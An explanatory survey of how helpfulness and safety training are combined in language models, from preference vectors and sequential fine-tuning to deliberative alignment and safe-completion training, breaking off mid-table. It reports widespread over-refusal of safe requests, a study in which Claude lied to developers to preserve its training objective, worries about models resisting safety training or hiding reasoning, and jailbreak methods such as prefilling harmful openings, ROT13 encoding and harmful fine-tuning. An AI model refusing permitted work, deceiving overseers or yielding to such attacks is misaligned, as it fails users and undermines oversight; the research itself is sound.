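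The theorem suggests why this might work. If the logarithms of the model's probabilities changed in proportion to its parameters, averaging the parameters would be the same as choosing a λ between 0 and 10, and an equal mixture would behave like a model trained at λ = 5. In practice the match is loose. The equal mixture scored 78.7% and 65.1%, which made it more helpful and less safe than the model trained at λ = 4.

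Merged models can also give muddled answers. When a user asked how to dox someone (publish their private details online), the 75% mixture replied that doxing should be done only ethically and with the person's consent, then listed steps to consider. The third-round Safe RLHF model instead repeated the same long refusal several times.

Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, take merging further. Starting from one fine-tuned model, they use DPO to train four versions: helpful, unhelpful, harmless and harmful. The unhelpful and harmful versions need no new data, because the researchers simply swap the preferred and rejected responses. Subtracting the unhelpful model's parameters from the helpful model's gives a helpfulness vector, and the other two models give a harmlessness vector in the same way. The final model is

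parameters = starting parameters + η₁ × helpfulness vector + η₂ × harmlessness vector

The developer can change η₁ and η₂ in seconds without further training. Neither vector depends on the other, so this method doesn't put one before the other.

On Llama-3.1-8B, Liang and colleagues set both values to 1 and compared the result with Safe RLHF:

| Measure | Preference vectors | Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|
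| Helpfulness (GPT-4o rating) | 6.09 | 5.94 |
| Harmlessness (GPT-4o rating) | 8.04 | 8.44 |
| Harmless questions refused | 10.1% | 21.2% |
| Training time | 4 hours | 19 hours |

The preference vectors seem to give up some safety for fewer needless refusals. In a small human evaluation, people clearly preferred them for helpfulness, while Safe RLHF did slightly better on harmlessness. Building the vectors with reinforcement learning instead of DPO raised both helpfulness and harmlessness scores on this model, but the resulting model refused about 70% of harmless questions.

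Someone still has to choose the two values, and Liang and colleagues settled on 1 by trial. The method also doesn't remove the conflict between goals. When they added vectors for honesty and psychological support, the model did better than the starting model on all four qualities but worse on some than it had with fewer vectors.

Chittepu and colleagues don't change the model's parameters. In the version that worked best, a model writes several responses to each prompt and the system picks the one with the highest helpfulness score minus λ times its cost. They estimated λ from a small set of prompts and chose 0.6 for Llama-3.2-3B. Raising it to 2 made the responses less helpful and only slightly safer. A developer can change λ at any time, but Safe RLHF still had the best balance of helpfulness and safety of all the methods they tested. Choosing among responses also can't help when none of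 them is safe, so the exploration problem would return every time someone used a strongly compliant model.

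## What the second stage costs the first

The second stage of training usually weakens some of what the model learned in the first, although in theory training for helpfulness and then for harmlessness produces the same model as the reverse order. Harmlessness training can make a model less helpful or worse at mathematics, and training on harmless tasks can make a safe model less safe. The size of the loss depends on the data, the method and the order.

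### The same data in both orders

In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) tested both training orders on Anthropic's 2022 comparisons. They used DPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on up to 9,000 helpfulness pairs and then on as many harmlessness pairs, and repeated the experiment with the stages swapped. After each stage, they tested the model on 1,000 new pairs of each kind.

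The model didn't write any responses in these tests. Instead, the researchers calculated how far training had moved it towards the preferred response in each pair:

margin = β × [log(P(preferred) / P(rejected)) − log(P₀(preferred) / P₀(rejected))]

P is the trained model's probability for a response, P₀ is the original model's, and β is 0.3. Accuracy is the share of pairs with a positive margin, so the original model scores 50% by definition.

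| Order | Preference tested | After first stage | After second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, then harmlessness | Helpfulness | 66.1% | 55.4% |
| Helpfulness, then harmlessness | Harmlessness | 41.1% | 59.7% |
| Harmlessness, then helpfulness | Helpfulness | 38.1% | 57.8% |
| Harmlessness, then helpfulness | Harmlessness | 67.0% | 61.4% |

Whichever preference was trained first, the other fell below 50%, much as the April 2022 preference models scored below chance on the kind of data they weren't trained on. The second stage then reversed part of the first. Harmlessness training cut the average helpfulness margin by 69%, while helpfulness training cut the average harmlessness margin by only 24%. Harmlessness training strengthened the model's preference for the more helpful response in only 39% of pairs, and weakened it most where it had been strongest.

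The final model scored better on both measures when harmlessness training came first, but only by about two points. With 1,000 test pairs, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and the researchers used a single random seed. Under the theorem, either order should give identical results here, because each stage used the same β and measured drift from its starting model. Differences this small don't contradict the theorem, but they do suggest that putting helpfulness first has no advantage on this data.

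Forgetting may explain only part of the fall in helpfulness. If the two sets of comparisons reward conflicting behaviour, no model can fully satisfy both. Bhandari and colleagues didn't train a model on both sets at once, so we can't tell from their results how much of the fall comes from the conflict and how much from training in sequence.

### When the earlier preference survives

The results were different on PKU-SafeRLHF, where many harmlessness pairs contrast a refusal with a clearly unsafe answer. When harmlessness was trained first, its accuracy was 95.6% after that stage and 95.9% after helpfulness training. When helpfulness was trained first, its accuracy fell from 67.3% to 57.4% after harmlessness training. The average helpfulness margin doubled even so, which means large gains on some pairs must have outweighed losses on many others. Training harmlessness first again gave slightly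 higher final accuracy on both measures, with 58.7% against 57.4% for helpfulness and 95.9% against 95.4% for harmlessness.

When Bhandari and colleagues trained for instruction-following and honesty instead, each stage improved both qualities in either order. Training in sequence therefore doesn't always cause forgetting. Models can retain a strong or compatible preference through a second stage, but they partly lost the weaker and more conflicting preferences in Anthropic's data.

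To look for a cause of the losses, the researchers compared the direction in which the second stage moved the parameters with the direction that would have improved the first goal. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones. The averages in all their experiments lay between −0.007 and 0.028, so the two directions were apparently almost perpendicular. The researchers suggest that gradual drift, or the absence of the earlier data, explains the losses better than direct opposition does.

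Two random directions among the 84 million parameters that Bhandari and colleagues trained would also be almost perpendicular, so this result rules out a strong pull against helpfulness but not a weak, consistent one. They call the evidence suggestive.

Their experiment also differs from the pipelines that begin with a helpful-only model. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was already helpful and safe, so the first stage adjusted an assistant instead of creating one. The researchers froze the original parameters and trained only LoRA adapters, sets of added parameters equal to about 1% of the model. Training all the parameters of a helpful-only model could change it much more.

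### Safety fades too

The main argument for putting safety last is that no later stage can then erode it. *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (2024) supports this with experiments in which models learned a safety task and a capability task, such as answering science questions, in both orders. The models forgot more of the safety task when it came first than of the capability task when that came first. Capability mostly survived later safety training and sometimes improved.

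This seems to conflict with Bhandari and colleagues' finding that helpfulness was the more fragile preference. But a correct answer to a science question is rarely unsafe, while the most helpful response to a red-team prompt often is. *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* also suggests that capability survived partly because some safety tasks used the same question-and-answer format.

Later training can make a model less safe even when nothing in that training is harmful. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, took instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B and trained them to write code, summarise German text and answer science questions, one task after another. They tried all six orders and tested the models on 240 harmful requests from HarmBench. Both models became less safe in every order. On average, the share of requests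 that drew a harmful answer rose from 52.1% to 68.7% for Mistral and from 5.8% to 33.5% for Llama.

The order of the tasks made a large difference. Science questions raised Llama's rate only to 10.4% when they came first, but the rate averaged 47.7% when they came last. A developer who tests each task separately could therefore badly underestimate the effect of a sequence.

Llama also became less likely to refuse safe requests. Its refusal rate on the hardest prompts in OR-Bench, a set of safe requests that look unsafe, fell from 72.4% to about 12% after training on the three tasks. The training seems to have made the model more compliant in general, which is an improvement when requests are safe but dangerous when they are harmful.

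These results favour putting safety training last while the developer controls the training. They are less reassuring once customers can fine-tune the finished model, because that fine-tuning comes after any safety training.

### The safety tax

Late safety training also makes reasoning models worse at reasoning, a loss that Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) call the "safety tax" in their paper *Safety Tax*. They studied s1.1-32B, which other researchers had made by training the ordinary model Qwen-32B-Instruct to reason at length. To make it safer, they used supervised fine-tuning, with five passes over 1,000 examples.

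They tried two kinds of safety data. DirectRefusal, which they built, answers each harmful question with a short, fixed thought and a refusal. SafeChain contains long reasoning written by another model. In the table, reasoning accuracy is the average over three mathematics and science benchmarks, and the harmful answers come from the responses to 1,000 BeaverTails prompts.

| Model | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
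|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training (s1.1-32B) | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B, then DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B, then SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Reasoning training had made the model much less safe, so it needed further training to restore safety. Training on DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers but left the model worse at reasoning than it had been before any reasoning training. One likely reason is that 1,000 copies of the same short thought taught the model to stop thinking early, and the data contained no ordinary problems to preserve longer reasoning. Training on SafeChain harmed reasoning much less but left nearly a third of the answers harmful.

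Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern in two other reasoning models based on the same Qwen model, one from DeepSeek and one called LIMO. DirectRefusal lowered each model's accuracy on the science test GPQA by about 15 points. SafeChain lowered the DeepSeek model's accuracy by only 1 point, perhaps because a related DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain data, but harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. SafeChain lowered LIMO's accuracy by 8 points and made it no safer.

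One study concluded that the trade-off seems unavoidable in this kind of pipeline. But its experiments used only supervised fine-tuning and only safety data, and researchers have since reduced the trade-off by changing both the training method and the data.

### Ways to reduce the tax

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, suspected that much of the damage comes from training a model on text unlike its own. To reduce it, they asked the model to restate the reasoning and answer in each safety example in its own words. If the model wrote without stopping, or commented on the task instead of doing it, they kept the original text.

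They tested the method on s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of Huang and colleagues' model. Before safety training, s1.1-7B averaged 57.8% on reasoning and 38.3% on safety.

| Safety data | Reasoning: original wording | Reasoning: reworded | Safety: original wording | Safety: reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

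Rewording recovered about three-quarters of the reasoning ability lost to DirectRefusal, but only a fifth of the smaller loss to STAR-1, a dataset with carefully filtered reasoning about safety policies. Training on any of the three reworded versions still lowered reasoning scores by 9 to 16 points. The safety averages leave out the BeaverTails prompts, on which the model trained with R1-ACT gave harmful answers 40% of the time, whether it was trained on the original or the reworded version.

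Xie and colleagues found that as few as ten examples could make the model refuse harmful requests effectively. Safety training may mostly activate knowledge the model already has, in which case long training on safety data has drawbacks and little benefit. The same idea led Lee and colleagues to have models write their own safety data in ThinkSafe. On the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, ThinkSafe improved safety more than reinforcement learning did, left reasoning ability similar, and took much less time.

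Ordinary chat models lose ability to safety training too, and there the amount of data seems important. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, used DPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons. The full dataset lowered its average on five general benchmarks by 5.42 points. They then selected 5% of the pairs by looking for three features:

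- The original model has no strong preference between the two responses. If it already prefers the better one, it has little to learn, and if it strongly prefers the worse one, training has to change it a great deal.
- The two responses have similar lengths, so that length doesn't dominate the update.
- The vocabulary differs from that of general tasks, which should reduce interference with them.

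Training on the selected pairs lowered helpfulness by only 0.93 points and raised accuracy on new harmlessness comparisons by 10.8 points, compared with 8.7 for the full dataset. A random 5% of the pairs lowered helpfulness by only 1.08 points, so the drop was smaller than with the full dataset mostly because the model trained on less data. Selection mainly improved what the model learned about harmlessness, since the random pairs raised accuracy by only 7.0 points.

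A third approach trains for safety and reasoning in the same updates. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, began with a short round of supervised fine-tuning on safety reasoning, then used reinforcement learning on a mixture of harmful requests, reasoning problems and harmless prompts. At each step they calculated the change that would improve safety, s, and the change that would improve reasoning, r. If the two conflicted, meaning that their dot product s·r was negative, they removed the conflicting part:

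corrected s = s − (s·r / r·r) × r

The corrected safety change is perpendicular to the reasoning change, so a small enough step no longer reduces reasoning performance. Larger steps can still reduce it, but the researchers prove a limit on the total loss.

| Model | Safety before | Safety after | General ability before | General ability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 31.0 | 82.7 | 45.9 | 47.4 |
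| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 44.0 | 92.8 | 65.5 | 64.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 65.8 | 94.3 | 73.4 | 73.8 |

On average the loss of capability almost disappeared, although the 7-billion-parameter model's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell from 39.8% to 33.7%. Both parts of the method, the correction and the reasoning data, contributed. Without the correction, accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark was 90.6% instead of 93.1%. Leaving out the reasoning data had the same effect on mathematics and hurt programming more.

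Safety training preserved the models' reasoning but made them considerably less helpful, because they refused many more safe requests. Across three sets of safe prompts, the original 7-billion-parameter model refused an average of 4.7%. After safety training without harmless prompts, it refused 47.7%. Adding harmless prompts to the training reduced this only to 22.3%.

### Mixing and replaying data

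Developers can also mix safety examples into helpfulness training instead of training in two separate stages. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2024), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on general instructions and added up to 2,000 examples of safe replies to harmful requests. They based the requests on questions from Anthropic's red-team data and used GPT-3.5 to write the replies. Adding a few hundred of these examples, about 3% of the training data, made the model substantially safer.

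Safety training hardly changed the model's general ability. Even with 2,000 safety examples, its accuracy on BoolQ, a reading comprehension test, was 77.1%, compared with 77.2% without any. But with that many examples, the model responded with exaggerated caution to more than half of 50 safe prompts, such as questions about how to kill time. Bianchi and colleagues suggest that the training data had too few safe requests that merely look dangerous. They also found that safety training on questions did not transfer well to commands, so safety data has to cover the ways people phrase requests, even when it is a small share of the training data.

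If training has to happen in stages, replay offers a similar benefit. The developer keeps some data from an earlier stage and includes it in later ones. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado added 500 replay examples to the 5,000 examples for each of their three tasks. Of these, 350 were harmful requests with refusals and 150 were safe requests with helpful answers. They compared two ways of learning from the same examples:

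loss = task loss + b × (−log P(stored response)) + a × (new scores − original scores)²

The second term trains the model to imitate the stored response. The third, called distillation, keeps the model's scores for possible next words close to the original model's. Setting a or b to zero removes one of these terms. The table shows averages over three task orders.

| Model | Training | Harmful requests answered | Safe XSTest prompts refused | Safe OR-Bench prompts refused |
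|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | None | 52.1% | 4.8% | 13.0% |
| Mistral-7B | Tasks only | 69.6% | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| Mistral-7B | Tasks and imitation | 1.0% | 28.0% | 66.4% |
| Mistral-7B | Tasks and distillation | 46.7% | 7.9% | 18.1% |
| Mistral-7B | Tasks and both | 7.1% | 17.3% | 60.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | None | 5.8% | 4.8% | 72.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | Tasks only | 38.3% | 3.5% | 11.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | Tasks and imitation | 1.2% | 24.9% | 77.2% |
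| Llama-3-8B | Tasks and distillation | 4.9% | 4.5% | 74.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | Tasks and both | 1.4% | 10.5% | 72.3% |

Distillation preserves the original model's behavior. It keeps Llama's low rate of harmful answers but also its excessive caution, and it leaves Mistral answering nearly half of the harmful requests. Imitation makes both models very safe, but they also refuse many more safe XSTest prompts. Neither form of replay noticeably hurt performance on the three tasks, so a developer who checked only those scores would miss the extra refusals.

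The researchers could partly control this by changing the proportions in the replay data. When they used equal numbers of harmful and safe requests in two task orders on Mistral, refusals of the OR-Bench prompts fell by 11 to 15 points, while harmful answers rose by 1 to 6 points.

Constitutional AI mixes helpfulness and harmlessness data in both of its stages, so the final assistant is never trained on harmlessness data alone. This probably avoids much of the loss that Bhandari and colleagues measured.

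### Safety during pretraining

Developers could also teach a model about harm while it is still learning to predict text. One way is to label harmful passages in the training data, so that the model learns what they contain without learning to produce them by default. If harmful habits are harder to unlearn than to avoid learning, this should work better than correcting them afterwards.

Safety data can work better when it is introduced partway through pretraining rather than at the start. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) compares models that first received this data at different points. With ordinary sampling, models that first received it after 20% or 60% of pretraining were the safest. Models that saw only safe text throughout were the least safe, perhaps because they had never learned to tell harmful text from harmless text. Starting in the middle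 also best protected the models' safety when they were later fine-tuned on harmless data.

The best time to introduce safety data depended on how the models generated text. With SafeBeam, a generation method that steers a model towards safe continuations, models did best when pretraining included safety data from the start. The results with ordinary sampling still suggest a modest version of the usual order, in which a model learns some general language first but trains on safety data long before it becomes an assistant. The drawback is that redoing pretraining to change the safety policy costs far more than redoing a fine-tuning stage.

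### Refusals that are a few words deep

Late safety training often changes little beyond the opening of a response, which may be one reason it is so easy to undo. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared the predictions of chat models and their pretrained versions at each token (a word or piece of a word) of a harmful answer. The predictions differed greatly for the first few tokens and much less after that.

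Changing the first few words of a model's answers can be enough to make it look safe. The pretrained Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of 330 harmful instructions. Forcing its answers to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot" lowered the rate to 2.1% without any further training. Pretraining had already taught the model how a refusal usually continues, so safety training only needed to teach it to begin one.

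The weakness appears when the opening of the model's answer changes. If an attacker supplies the first words of a harmful answer, the chat model tends to continue it. Qi and colleagues found that its rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50% as they supplied more words. Fine-tuning also changes the opening words faster than later ones. Training Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9% in six updates.

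Much of this comes from how models learn from text. Training a model to imitate a refusal raises each correct token's score in proportion to 1 − P, where P is the probability the model already gives that token. If a pretrained model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 2%, 1 − P is 0.98. Once the refusal is under way, the model may give the next word a probability of 95%, so 1 − P is only 0.05. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) uses this kind of argument to prove that, under certain conditions, SFT and DPO mostly change the early tokens. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) extends the concern to RLHF and adds that training signals concentrate on early tokens because they influence every later prediction.

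Reinforcement learning has another limitation, similar to the exploration problem. Once a model nearly always begins with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful opening during training, so it gets little practice at recovering from one and is rarely penalized for failing to.

Safety training changes mainly the first few tokens of a reply partly because it comes late. This shortcut exists because pretraining has already taught the model how refusals continue, but late training doesn't have to take it. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that learned to assess a request and commit to a decision before replying. Its safety training changed the predictions throughout the assessment, with the largest changes around the decision. OpenAI's deliberative alignment, which trains models to reason about written safety rules before they answer, also gives safety training more text to work on.

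As a remedy, Qi and colleagues added training examples in which a response begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal. This changed the model's predictions at later points in harmful answers and often made it more resistant to common attacks. They also reduced the damage from later fine-tuning by limiting how much it could change the probabilities of the first few tokens.

A pipeline with a helpful-only model can easily produce such recovery examples. A developer could keep the first sentence or two of each harmful draft instead of discarding it all, add a change of course based on the revision, and train the final assistant to predict only the added text. The assistant would then learn to abandon a harmful answer it had begun, as well as to avoid beginning one.

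## Later pipelines that keep the order

In 2024, OpenAI published two training pipelines that, like Constitutional AI, use a helpful-only model. In these pipelines the model writes safety data to fit a detailed policy, whereas in Constitutional AI it revises harmful drafts. This method became more effective once models could reason at length, because a model that reasons through the policy can often write an acceptable answer on the first attempt. In 2025, OpenAI also changed the goal of the training from refusing dangerous requests to giving as much help as safety allows.

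### Scoring responses with written rules

Constitutional AI's principles are general, so they leave much of the judgment about what counts as harmful to the feedback model. Mu and colleagues wanted tighter control, so their policy specifies which requests the model should answer, which it should refuse briefly, and which it should refuse with sympathy, such as requests for methods of self-harm.

They split the policy into yes-or-no statements about a response, for example that it contains a short apology or that it criticises the user. Written rules then rank the possible combinations. When the model should refuse, a short apology with a plain refusal ranks highest, a judgmental refusal ranks lower, and disallowed content ranks lowest. A helpful-only model writes responses of different ranks to about 6,700 prompts. A helpful-only model also acts as the grader, estimating the probability that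 each statement is true. During reinforcement learning, these probabilities adjust the score from a preference model trained only on helpfulness:

reward = helpfulness score + w₁ × p₁ + w₂ × p₂ + …

Each p is one of the grader's probabilities, and each w is a weight. To set the weights, the researchers take pairs in which response A should rank above response B and minimise

loss = max(0, 1 + reward of B − reward of A)

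The loss is zero once A leads by at least one point. Each type of request has only about 20 weights, which a laptop can fit in a couple of minutes, so a developer can change the rules without retraining the preference model.

Mu and colleagues compared this rule-based reward with ordinary human safety labels. Researchers who knew the policy well judged the responses without knowing which model wrote them.

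| Training | Responses with no disallowed content | Safe requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Helpfulness and human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% |
| Helpfulness and rule-based reward | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The helpful-only model looks safer here than it was, because only 70 of the 353 prompts called for a refusal. On 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, 31% of its responses were unsafe, compared with 4% for the model trained with rules and 0.2% for the one trained with human labels. Training with rules instead of human labels therefore made the model slightly less safe but avoided most of the needless refusals.

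Some of the over-refusal came from a gap in the human data. In the researchers' first attempt, the model refused every safe request in the test because the data contained too few examples of refusals ranked low. They had to fix this before making the comparison above. With written rules, a developer can state directly that refusing a safe request is bad. But the rules only affect the reward, so the model still has to learn the policy from its scores.

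### Deliberative alignment, step by step

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to teach a model the text of the policy itself. The company used it for its o-series reasoning models, including o1. The training has five steps:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model for helpfulness, with no safety-related data.
2. It gives the model requests that raise safety questions, with the relevant part of the safety policy in the system prompt, and collects the model's reasoning and answers.
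3. A judge model that also has the policy scores the results, and OpenAI keeps the best ones.
4. OpenAI removes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes the helpful model on the requests, reasoning and answers.
5. Reinforcement learning then improves the model's reasoning, using the judge's scores as an additional reward.

Removing the policy in the fourth step is what makes the model learn it. The fine-tuning loss is

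loss = −log P(reasoning, answer | request)

but the reasoning and answer came from a model that had both the request and the policy. The reasoning refers to rules that no longer appear in the prompt, so the model can predict it well only by learning what those rules are. Researchers call this context distillation. It also means that OpenAI doesn't have to put pages of policy in front of every user's request. PolicyAlign later used the same idea on models that already had safety training.

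The judge can check the model's reasoning in the supervised stage. During reinforcement learning, it sees only the request and the final answer, according to *Deliberative alignment*, an explainer from BlueDot Impact, which teaches AI safety. If training penalised bad reasoning directly, the model might learn to leave it out of the written reasoning but still act on it.

In one of OpenAI's examples of o1 applying the policy, a user asks how to take payments for a porn site without the police tracing him. He encodes the request in ROT13, which replaces each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet, and tells the model not to print the decoded message. In its reasoning, o1 decodes the request, notes that the user is trying to trick it, and recalls that the policy prohibits helping people break the law. It answers only, "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that."

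Anthropic's researchers would have called this answer evasive in 2022, since it gives no reason. But the model was following OpenAI's style guidelines, which called for a short refusal in such cases, and a model that learns a policy precisely also learns its unhelpful parts.

### Differences from Constitutional AI

Astral Codex Ten's *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* sums up deliberative alignment as "constitutional AI + chain of thought" (written reasoning). This is fair in that both methods start from written rules, have a helpful-only model write much of the safety data, and use an AI model to judge responses. They differ in two important ways.

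In deliberative alignment, the model consults the policy before it answers instead of criticising and revising a harmful draft, so its reasoning largely replaces the critique. The model also learns the policy itself, whereas SL-CAI trains only on the revised answers, not on the principles used to produce them. OpenAI argues that a model which has to infer the rules from examples learns them inefficiently and misplaces the boundary between safe and unsafe requests.

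Without the harmful drafts, the pipeline loses its strongest reason for using a helpful-only model. Such a model may still be useful because it has no earlier safety training that could override the policy in its prompt. But it may still refuse some requests, as OpenAI's helpful-only o3-mini did. In this pipeline, it could then produce training examples in which it refuses more than the policy requires, and the judge would have to catch them.

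In *On Deliberative Alignment*, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the method relies too heavily on the model's own judgement. A model interprets the policy, another model grades the interpretation, and people check the results only after training. A mistake shared by both models could grow at each stage. He thinks the method works well for teaching a model to follow a content policy but would be frightening as a company's main way of giving a model good goals.

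One of his worries is that a capable model trained first purely for helpfulness might resist later safety training to keep the goals it has acquired. The worry has some basis, since BlueDot Impact mentions an Anthropic study in which Claude lied to its developers to preserve its original training objective. But it applies to any pipeline with more than one stage. Training for harmlessness first could also produce a model that resists becoming more helpful.

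### Results on jailbreaks and over-refusal

OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on jailbreaks from the StrongREJECT benchmark and on safe prompts from XSTest. None of the other models matched o1 on both tests. OpenAI published this comparison as a chart, but its system cards give figures for related tests.

OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) explains how the company scores such tests. An automated grader checks whether a response contains anything that OpenAI's policy prohibits and, for safe requests, whether the model complied. OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* gives these results for GPT-4o and two of the smaller o-series models:

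| Test | GPT-4o | o1-mini | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard harmful requests: safe responses | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Harder harmful requests: safe responses | 80% | 93% | 90% |
| Standard safe requests: answered | 90% | 89% | 92% |
| XSTest safe requests: answered | 88% | 95% | 88% |

The o-series models were clearly safer on the harder requests. Their advantage on safe requests was smaller and less consistent, since o3-mini answered no more of the XSTest prompts than GPT-4o did.

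The difference was much larger for requests that combine text and images. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* reports that GPT-4o answered only 48% of the safe requests, while o1 answered 96%, but o1's share of safe responses was slightly lower, at 96% compared with 99%. OpenAI later reported that o1 and o3 each responded safely to 97% of StrongREJECT prompts and o4-mini to 96%, which leaves little room to measure further progress.

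These comparisons don't isolate the effect of deliberative alignment, because GPT-4o also lacks the o-series models' reasoning training. A model that reasons might recognise more jailbreaks even with ordinary safety training. Mowshowitz adds that the tests used jailbreaks designed for models that don't deliberate about a policy, so attacks aimed at the reasoning might work better.

OpenAI's researchers also ran ablations, leaving out parts of the training to see what each contributed. According to the paper's introduction, reproduced in the Chinese commentary *LLMs之o3:《Deliberative Alignment》*, supervised fine-tuning on the policy-based reasoning gave the model a strong start, and reinforcement learning then refined that reasoning. The introduction gives no figures for this. The two stages of Constitutional AI have similar roles.

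### Rewarding safe partial answers

Deliberative alignment taught o1 and o3 to decide whether to comply or refuse. This binary choice works poorly for dual-use requests, which may be safe to answer in general terms but dangerous to answer in detail. In 2025, Yuan and colleagues replaced this approach with safe-completion training, which OpenAI used for GPT-5.

The supervised stage works as before, except that the policy prompt now lets the model answer fully, give general guidance without operational details, or refuse with a brief reason and suggest alternatives. Yuan and colleagues call the model that writes the examples for this stage a base reasoning model. They refer to deliberative alignment for the details, so this model is presumably helpful-only too.

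The main change is in reinforcement learning. Two reward models score each response from 0 to 1, one for helpfulness and one for safety, and the reward is the product:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Suppose that a user asks a dual-use question and the model samples three responses.

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Flat refusal | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
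| Safe partial answer | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |

The partial answer scores much higher. In refusal training, a reward that checked only whether the model had correctly refused would instead favour the flat refusal.

Multiplying the scores also differs from adding them with a weight λ on safety, as the constrained methods do. If λ were 0.5, the three responses would score 0.9, 0.7 and 1.2, so the dangerous instructions would outscore the refusal. A larger λ would correct this, but someone would have to find the right value. With multiplication, a response that clearly violates the policy scores zero, however helpful it is.

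The product is less strict about borderline responses. A slightly unsafe answer that scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.8 for safety gets 0.72, slightly more than the fully safe partial answer. The amount of dangerous detail the model learns to include therefore depends on how much the safety model lowers scores for minor violations.

The helpfulness score also rewards indirect help, such as a clear explanation of a refusal or a safer way to reach the user's underlying goal. Training therefore encourages good refusals when even a partial answer would be unsafe. For example, in response to the request for details about igniting a pyrotechnic material, GPT-5 withholds the currents and battery types that o3 supplied, but recommends the relevant safety standards and offers to draft a list of questions for the manufacturer.

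OpenAI changed the policy on crime and other wrongdoing at the same time. Under the old policy, the model was supposed to refuse requests that sought, or closely resembled, advice on wrongdoing. Under the new one, it considers whether its response would make the harmful act materially easier. It may give a broad overview of common methods of car theft, but not a procedure. If a user says they intend to blow up a building, the model should still refuse, even if they ask only for general information.

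### The matched experiment

Yuan and colleagues tested the new training with two models similar to o4-mini. One learned to refuse and the other learned safe completion, but they had the same architecture, the same amount of safety training and otherwise the same post-training data. Each model wrote four responses to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. A reasoning model judged the user's intent from the prompt alone, then marked each response as safe or unsafe and rated the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 to 4.

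| User's intent | Effect on safety | Effect on helpfulness of safe responses |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | About the same | Small gain |
| Dual-use | Safer | Small gain |
| Malicious | About the same | Gain of more than 1 point |

Safety improved on requests with unclear intent, as the researchers expected. On malicious requests about illegal activity, the new model was slightly less safe than the other, but its unsafe answers tended to be less dangerous. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, it was about as safe as the other model and half a point more helpful.

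The large gain on malicious requests is weaker evidence of practical help than it appears. On the helpfulness scale, a flat refusal scores 1 by definition, general safety information scores 2, and appropriate alternatives that advance the user's goal score 3. A model that learns to add such information or alternatives to its refusals will therefore gain a point or two without answering more of the question. Some of the gain may also come from the new policy on wrongdoing, which allows general information that the old one did not.

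In a separate evaluation, three to five people compared the two models' responses to each of 2,000 prompts about illegal activity, without seeing OpenAI's policy. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses as safe, compared with 87% for the refusal model. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal model more helpful in 30%, with the rest tied. They also preferred the safe-completion model when they weighed safety and helpfulness together, so its advantage doesn't depend entirely on OpenAI's grading scale.

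The differences between OpenAI's released models were larger. GPT-5 Thinking was 9 percentage points safer than o3 on dual-use prompts and 10 points safer on malicious ones, and its safe responses were more helpful. Those differences reflect both safe-completion training and everything else that changed between the two models.

### Deliberative alignment in open models

Open models let outsiders test whether the method works with less capable models. In *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied it to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Deepthought-8B, a reasoning model of the same size. They wrote detailed safety rules for 12 categories of harm and had a model follow the rules when responding to hazardous requests from BeaverTails. GPT-4o then filtered the results, leaving 500 examples for supervised fine-tuning.

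They compared these detailed rules with a short, general safety instruction and example cases. A third version of the data contained only flat refusals. The table shows how often two kinds of jailbreak succeeded after training. In PAIR, an attacking model keeps rewording the request, and in PAP, the attacker misrepresents the request's purpose.

| Training data | Llama, PAIR | Llama, PAP | Deepthought, PAIR | Deepthought, PAP |
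|---|---|---|---|---|
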